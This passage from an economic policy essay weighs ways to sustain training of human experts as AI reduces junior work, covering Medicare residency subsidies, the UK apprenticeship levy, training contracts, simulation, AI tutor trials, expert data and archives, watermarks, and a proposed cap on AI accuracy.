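Medicare pays a hospital with one resident for every four beds 12.8% extra. The exponent in the payment formula is an estimate of how much teaching raises costs, but Congress chose the multiplier of 1.35. Congress's advisers have found that the payments may be up to twice what the evidence on costs justifies, so as much as $7.5 billion a year may pay for something other than training. Medicare also makes no deduction for the useful work that residents do.

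The number of medical residency places adapts slowly. Medicare limits most hospitals to the number of residents they had in 1996. Congress has since added 1,000 places. By September 2025, the government had allocated 600 of them, and only about half of the 393 hospitals that applied had received any. The United States has about 163,000 medical residents and is projected to be short of 187,000 doctors by 2037. Such a rigid formula would work badly for a profession if AI changed its work every year.

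In 2018, 70% of hospitals with residency programmes trained more people than Medicare would support. They could cover the extra cost from patients' fees, donations and other public programmes. This suggests that hospitals find residents worth having even without the full subsidy, and that some of the subsidy pays for training that would happen anyway. A law firm whose beginners no longer do profitable work would depend much more on a subsidy. Medicare has helped sustain a large training system for decades, but these figures can't show how much of it would disappear without Medicare's money.

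### The British apprenticeship levy

Since April 2017, British employers have paid 0.5% of any payroll above £3 million, so a firm with a payroll of £10 million pays £35,000 a year. In England, the money goes into an account that the firm can use for approved apprenticeship training but not for apprentices' wages, and the firm loses whatever it doesn't spend in time.

Nationally, the number of people starting apprenticeships has fallen by 31% since the levy began, and by 34% among young people, according to the Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025). The government wanted 3 million starts by 2020 and got about 2 million, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Investment in training and skills* (2023). But the government also made apprenticeships longer and more demanding in those years, which could have reduced the numbers even without the levy.

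*The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021) compared firms that paid the levy with similar firms that did not, before and after it began. Among the smaller levy payers, apprenticeship starts rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per 100 employees relative to the comparison firms. This is a substantial effect because these firms had started only about one intermediate or advanced apprentice per 100 employees in 2016. The researchers found no sign that firms replaced other training with apprenticeships.

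The levy may account for only part of the difference between firms that paid it and firms too small to pay. The smaller firms relied on government money for their apprentices, and a shortage of that money may have held them back.

The levy also changed who received the training. The share of apprenticeships started at the lowest level fell from as much as 60% to 37% by 2018/19, while higher-level apprenticeships multiplied. A survey by CIPD, the professional body for human resources, found employers relabelling courses for existing staff as apprenticeships to reclaim their levy payments. CIPD recommends letting firms spend up to half of the levy on other accredited training and reserving the rest for apprenticeships, mainly for young people. FE Week reported the IFS's criticism of a Labour Party plan for a broader levy under the heading "Significant deadweight costs", meaning money spent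 on training that firms would have paid for themselves.

The government factsheet *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026) describes new rules for 2026 that are meant to direct levy money to beginners. Employers pay nothing to train new apprentices under 25. For older ones, a firm that has used up its levy money must now pay 25% of the cost instead of 5%. New levy money expires after 12 months instead of 24, and the government has stopped funding 16 courses, including those for team leaders and operations managers.

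The changes do little for the professions that supply expert data. The government now funds master's-level apprenticeships, which include routes for solicitors and accountants, mainly for people who start between 16 and 21, according to the Department for Education's *Changes to funding for level 7 apprenticeships*, so a graduate who starts at 22 usually gets no funding. The government has also introduced an apprenticeship for administrative assistants, who do the kind of office work most exposed to AI. A levy can evidently increase the training it funds, so a levy meant to produce experts would have to fund new entrants to particular professions.

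### Contracts that bind trainees

A firm can protect its investment in training without public money by having beginners promise to stay for several years or repay the cost. In the law-firm example, a firm that could keep every expert it trained would gain $30,000 on each, whatever its competitors did. The burden falls on the trainee, who can't accept a better offer elsewhere.

In *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (2017), Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks used records from a large American trucking firm to test contracts under which drivers owed money if they left early. Drivers with these contracts were less likely to quit, and the firm earned more from training them. But the researchers estimated that the contracts made the drivers worse off.

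A trainee in an office profession would also risk getting poor training. A firm could bind a beginner for four years and have her spend them correcting the formatting of AI output. Her main protection is normally that she can leave, but the debt would stop her. Knowledge would also spread more slowly between firms; many economists think the free movement of engineers helped Silicon Valley succeed. California has restricted such contracts since January 2026, with an exception for approved apprenticeships. Such an exception is sensible if an outside body checks what trainees learn.

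### Firms that plan to hire more juniors

In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company had to rewrite its entry-level jobs because AI could do most of the ones from two or three years earlier, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). IBM's junior developers now do less routine coding and spend more time with clients and other teams. IBM also warned that hiring fewer juniors could leave it short of experienced managers within a few years, according to IMD's *How to build judgment when AI does the work* (2026). The storage company Dropbox is taking on 25% more interns and graduates.

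IBM repeated the plan in June, Fortune (2026) reports, but it declined to give hiring figures, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. Without a baseline or a count of people hired, outsiders can't tell whether IBM has carried out the plan. IBM also sells AI, so it benefits if people believe that companies can adopt AI and still hire junior workers. Large employers that keep many of their trainees have the most to gain from training them, and a small law firm may not be able to do the same.

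Catalini and colleagues suggest making firms liable for the harm their AI causes, which would give more of them a reason to employ reviewers. Firms that use AI, and ultimately their customers, would pay. But liability alone might not produce many new experts, because each firm could still hire its reviewers from competitors. Liability would raise senior pay first and affect training only later.

### Simulated practice

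Catalini and colleagues also want governments to provide wide access to simulated practice. An AI could play a client who leaves out an important fact and then an opposing lawyer who exploits the omission, before showing the beginning lawyer what she missed. Simulators are especially useful for rare cases. A medical resident who sees 3,000 patients a year would meet a one-in-a-thousand disease about three times in that year, while a simulator could present it thirty times in a week.

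Medicine and nursing offer the best tests of whether such practice carries over to real work. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden et al., 2014) randomly assigned students at ten American nursing schools to different amounts of simulation. Students who spent half their clinical hours in simulation did about as well on the licensing exam as those who spent nearly all their hours with patients. Managers rated the two groups about equally in their first six months at work. In the equation from Catalini and colleagues, these results would put σ, the value of a simulated hour compared with a real one, close to 1.

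Simulator training has also helped surgeons. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour and colleagues (2002) had half of 16 surgical residents practise on a simulator, then graded all 16 on real gallbladder operations. Those who had practised on the simulator made about a sixth as many errors as the others.

Both results come from simulators that experts designed around known procedures, and the nursing students still spent half of their clinical time with patients. Replacing nearly all of a junior lawyer's practice with AI-invented cases would be a much larger step. A model that has lost rare cases through recursive training can't put them into a simulator, so beginners would never learn to recognise them. Experts would have to write or check the hardest cases, and somebody would have to pay the beginners while they practised.

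### Tools and tutors that make people think

Employers could also change the AI tools that juniors use at work to give hints first or withhold the answer until the user has tried the problem. In the classroom experiments, people learned more when they made an attempt first, and hints avoided the harm to learning that ready answers caused.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), based on research at more than fifty companies, recommends that employers design tools that steer people towards learning. It also recommends planting random errors in AI's work and rewarding employees who notice them. Airport security software already does something similar by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

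Planted errors also give the junior immediate feedback, which real errors often don't. But they measure skill only roughly. If a junior reviews 500 drafts a year and 2% contain a planted error, she sees ten. If she catches seven, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. A firm would need about 100 planted errors to narrow that range to 60% to 79%. It would also have to remove every planted error she missed before the draft reached a client.

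Armstrong and Shah report no trial of these methods, and IMD concludes that companies have "no settled model" for training juniors alongside AI. Some companies choose not to automate certain tasks because people learn from doing them. This takes more time, so these companies face the same temptation to leave the training to competitors.

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most. The average gain would move a student from 50th to about 40th place in a group of 100.

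In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the service alone. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about 64th place in a class of 100.

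The trials differed in age group, subject, tutor and measure of success, so they can't show which difference mattered. Teachers organised the work in Sierra Leone, which may explain why students there used the tutor productively. If so, the savings would be limited because good teachers would still be needed. Stronger students also gained more, which would be a problem if it happened in professional training, where the aim is to bring beginners up to expert level.

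None of the three trials tested how people later performed at work. The trial with patent lawyers is the closest test, but it used a writing assistant rather than a tutor, and its effect on juniors was unclear.

### New expert data and old data

AI companies could employ experts directly instead of buying their time from data companies. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Direct employment gives experts steadier work and lets them improve the same rubrics over several years. But recruiting qualified doctors moves them from other employers without increasing the number of doctors.

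Training beginners would add experts, and in narrow fields an AI company could easily afford it. Supporting 100 trainees at Medicare's rate of about $173,000 each would cost $17 million a year, less than 1% of Mercor's revenue. But a trainee could later sell her skill to a competing developer, and a company that expects that AI won't need experts in ten years won't pay for someone who needs ten years to qualify.

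Other proposals are to pay the people whose work already trains AI. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies should pay people for the data they now give away, so that they have a reason to supply more and better data. Payment could persuade a retired engineer to write up an unusual failure, but it is unlikely to persuade many people to become engineers. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors about $3,000 a book to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, and even that much for every book would be little compared with the cost of years of training.

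Archives of text from before generative AI protect against model collapse. The programmer John Graham-Cumming keeps a public list of such collections and compares them to steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Physicists value that steel because it is less radioactive. GitHub stored a copy of its public code from February 2020 on film in an Arctic mine. Storage is cheap, but an archive from 2020 can't cover later developments, such as a drug that went on sale in 2026.

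Labels showing where text came from would let developers find human work among newer text. One such label is a watermark. Each time the model chooses a word, a secret rule marks half of the possible words, and the model picks marked words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A person who writes 200 words would use about 100 marked words by chance. The probability of using 140 or more without the watermark is less than one in ten million. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make AI-generated content recognisable to machines. Catalini and colleagues propose cryptographic records of where data came from.

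Labels on AI-generated text work only if developers apply them and users leave them in place. Rewriting a text can remove a watermark, and people can run downloaded models without one. A label also can't show whether a text is accurate.

The table separates the effect of each measure on people from its effect on data.

| Measure | Adds experts | Adds new expert data | Preserves old data |
|---|---|---|---|
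| AI companies hire qualified experts | No | Yes | No |
| AI companies train beginners | Yes | Yes, after some years | No |
| Payment for new contributions | Few | Yes | No |
| Payment for existing works | Few | Little | Helps developers keep access |
| Archives from before generative AI | No | No | Yes |
| Labels of origin | No | No | Make human text easier to find |

### A moratorium and a cap on accuracy

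Acemoglu and colleagues derive a more drastic policy from their model of knowledge collapse. A regulator would make AI's advice about individual cases less accurate to give people a reason to keep learning. The regulator would first impose a moratorium on the advice, during which people would rebuild their shared knowledge through their own efforts. Once there was enough knowledge to sustain itself, the regulator would allow the advice again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that makes people best off in the long run. A community that already knew enough could skip the moratorium, and an AI less accurate than the cap would need no restriction.

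The regulator would enforce the cap by adding random error. Suppose an AI estimates the right dose of a drug with a typical error of 5 milligrams, and the cap allows no better than 10. Independent errors add up as squares, so the regulator has to add an error of:

√(10² − 5²) = 8.7 milligrams

Some patients would get a worse dose so that doctors kept learning about the drug.

The model measures welfare as an average over an unlimited future, so losses during a moratorium of fixed length do not affect the result. Suppose the moratorium lowers welfare by 10 units a year for ten years and then raises it by 1 unit a year forever. This is an improvement by the model's measure. But if people value next year's welfare 5% less than this year's, the losses are worth about 77 units and the later gains only 12. Patients who died during the ten years for lack of good advice would not benefit from the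 later gains.

The regulator would also need to set the cap very precisely. In the case where knowledge can collapse completely, and for a very large community, the model implies:

best cap ÷ accuracy at which collapse is unavoidable = elasticity ÷ (elasticity + 1)

If the elasticity of effort is 5, the best cap is 83% of the accuracy at which collapse becomes unavoidable. A regulator who overestimated that accuracy by more than 20% would set the cap too high to prevent the collapse. If the elasticity is 10, an overestimate of just over 10% would be enough. Nobody has measured the elasticity in any profession, so no regulator could be that precise today.

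Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could enforce a cap on AI accuracy. No company gains by making its product worse, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in an agreement to limit it. Accuracy is also hard to define in law because it has many dimensions. They consider rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, more practical. Even a rule limited to medicine could expose hospitals to lawsuits for knowingly giving their doctors worse advice.

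The same model supports gentler policies. In the model, better ways to pool what people learn always make them better off and make collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. Acemoglu and colleagues also point out that minimum years of medical training keep effort from falling too far. Hospitals could also have doctors record their own diagnosis before the AI shows its answer. The patient would still get the most accurate advice, and the doctor would spend a few more minutes on the case.

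### The case for doing nothing

Governments could instead leave the matter to employers and students. If experts become scarce, their pay rises, which gives beginners a reason to train and firms a reason to keep the people they have. Pay may already be responding. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis cited by IMD, wages in the occupations most exposed to AI have risen 8.5% since 2022, more than the national average, with most of the gains going to experienced workers.

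The rise in pay may not have to be large. In the law-firm example, a beginner costs her firm $60,000 more than she brings in. Suppose she accepts $60,000 less in pay, borrows that amount, qualifies after ten years and then works for thirty. To repay the loan, she would need about $6,400 a year in extra pay as an expert at 5% interest, or about $16,500 at 10%. Students do respond to expected pay. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that the number of Americans studying engineering followed the earnings they could expect from it.

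AI may also make the missing experts unnecessary before anyone notices the gap. If models can learn without expert judges by the early 2030s, a residency fund set up now would train people for work that no longer exists. In the law-firm example, $60,000 of training produces an expert who is worth $90,000 more than her pay, so the training is worthwhile only if the chance that she will still be needed is above two-thirds. If a shortage doubled that surplus to $180,000, the chance would only have to be above one-third. People who agree on the costs can therefore still disagree about whether to intervene, because they differ on how likely AI is to make experts unnecessary.

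Existing schemes also give reason to doubt that governments would spend the money well. British employers used levy money to train managers they already had, and Medicare may pay up to twice what indirect training costs justify. Organisations that receive a subsidy will defend it even if the profession no longer needs more people.

Kallel and El Louadi favour better pooling of human knowledge, but they want researchers to measure how people respond to AI before governments act on the collapse model. People may spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, in which case the loss of knowledge might never happen. They suggest watching whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they learn, which should eventually happen if AI is using up the knowledge it depends on.

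The main weakness of waiting for higher pay to attract new experts is that training takes time. Pay rises only once experts are scarce, and someone drawn by the higher pay may then need ten years to qualify. A student choosing a profession today can see that few firms are hiring beginners but can only guess what experts will earn in 2040. She may also be unable to borrow at 5%. Her future pay wouldn't reflect much of what she would do for others, such as teaching beginners or reporting a dangerous side effect. If AI advice got worse, that warning would also come late, because many of the people who could correct it might have retired by then.

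These objections matter more for hospitals and courts than for AI developers, who need few experts. They also apply less if a profession keeps training some beginners. A law firm that still takes two beginners a year instead of ten has partners who know how to teach, and it can take more if AI stalls. If the firm had stopped taking beginners in 2023, it might have nobody left in the 2040s who had trained one.
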